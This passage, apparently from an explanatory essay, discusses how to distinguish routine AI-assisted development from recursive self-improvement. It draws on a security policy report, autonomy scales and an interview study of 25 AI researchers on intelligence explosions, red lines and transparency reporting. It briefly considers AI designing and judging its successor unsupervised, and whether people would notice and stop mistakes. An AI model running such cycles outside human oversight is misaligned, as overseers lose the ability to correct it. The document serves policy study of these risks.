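AI companies already use AI for much of their programming, so a definition of recursive self-improvement that counted every use would include ordinary work. Jackson wrote *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* for the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy nonprofit. In it, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

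Asking about configurations as well as models makes sense because the same model can be used in very different ways. One laboratory might use it to suggest changes that an engineer reads and tests, while another might have it design a successor, start the training run and judge the result overnight, unsupervised. An ability test would give the model the same score in both laboratories. Google DeepMind likewise expects acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working routines rather than from one model. It gives this as a reason for milder security at the acceleration level, since a thief who took only the model would get less of the benefit.

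Another way to draw the distinction is with a scale of autonomy. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale that researchers in China proposed in September 2026. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI directs more of it at each higher level. The researchers call the goal "the last AI built by humans", which echoes Good's last invention. AI researchers interviewed in 2025 described a simpler, three-stage progression in which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction, and finally carries out the whole research cycle.

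Scales like these measure how much of the work people still do, not its speed. Autonomy matters more for whether anyone would notice and stop a mistake, while speed matters more for how much time they would have to do so.

### What AI researchers expect

The three-stage progression comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

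Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten were recommended by earlier participants or were contacts from an AI safety training program. This is a good way to find people who have thought about the question, but it doesn't reliably show what AI researchers in general believe, because someone who considered the idea silly would have been less likely to write about it, be recommended or accept the invitation.

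Seventeen of the 25 described a progression like the one above. This is weaker agreement about automation than it may seem, because Field and colleagues defined the systems in question as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which Claude already does at Anthropic. Field and colleagues chose this broad definition over an existing one, which required AI to replace any remote research worker, to avoid leading the participants.

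Their much stricter definition of an intelligence explosion required each generation of AI to build the next one faster and better than before, until the process no longer needed people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. A participant could doubt this kind of explosion and still expect AI to double the pace of research, which would be enough for Google DeepMind's acceleration level.

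The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Participants suggested that people inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail repeatedly, but also that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. One participant said that anyone at a university who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. The split is weak evidence about who is right, because each group was small and both were under strong pressures.

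Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI would have plenty of ideas and that the difficulty would be telling the good ones from the bad. Like Hall, a scientist at a leading company believed in a "bootstrapping level", but placed it at the point where a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. The scientist argued that once models can do that, progress no longer has to wait for people. This requirement is far more modest than an IQ of 140 and easier to test, by checking how often a model's ranking of proposed experiments matches their results.

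Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The sorting of answers adds uncertainty, because one of the three researchers identified the themes alone and Claude assigned participants to the categories shown in the charts. The paper's summary reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly for internal or government use, but its main text reports that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did. Two earlier interview studies, which Field and colleagues cite, were smaller, with eight and five participants.

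The participants were divided over whether governments or companies should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response. One of them, a forecaster, thought that the more precisely someone defines a limit, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to catch. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being able to speed up research, or speed up research without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the real concern but too vague for an inspector to measure. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it revised its threshold twice in five months.

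A researcher at a leading company thought AI might pass any limit chosen now without much happening, so a ban at that point would only delay useful work. Another participant warned that a limit set too late would be useless. Five participants clearly preferred openness to fixed limits. They wanted companies to report regularly on how much of their research they had automated and which systems they were using internally, so that others could respond as evidence came in.
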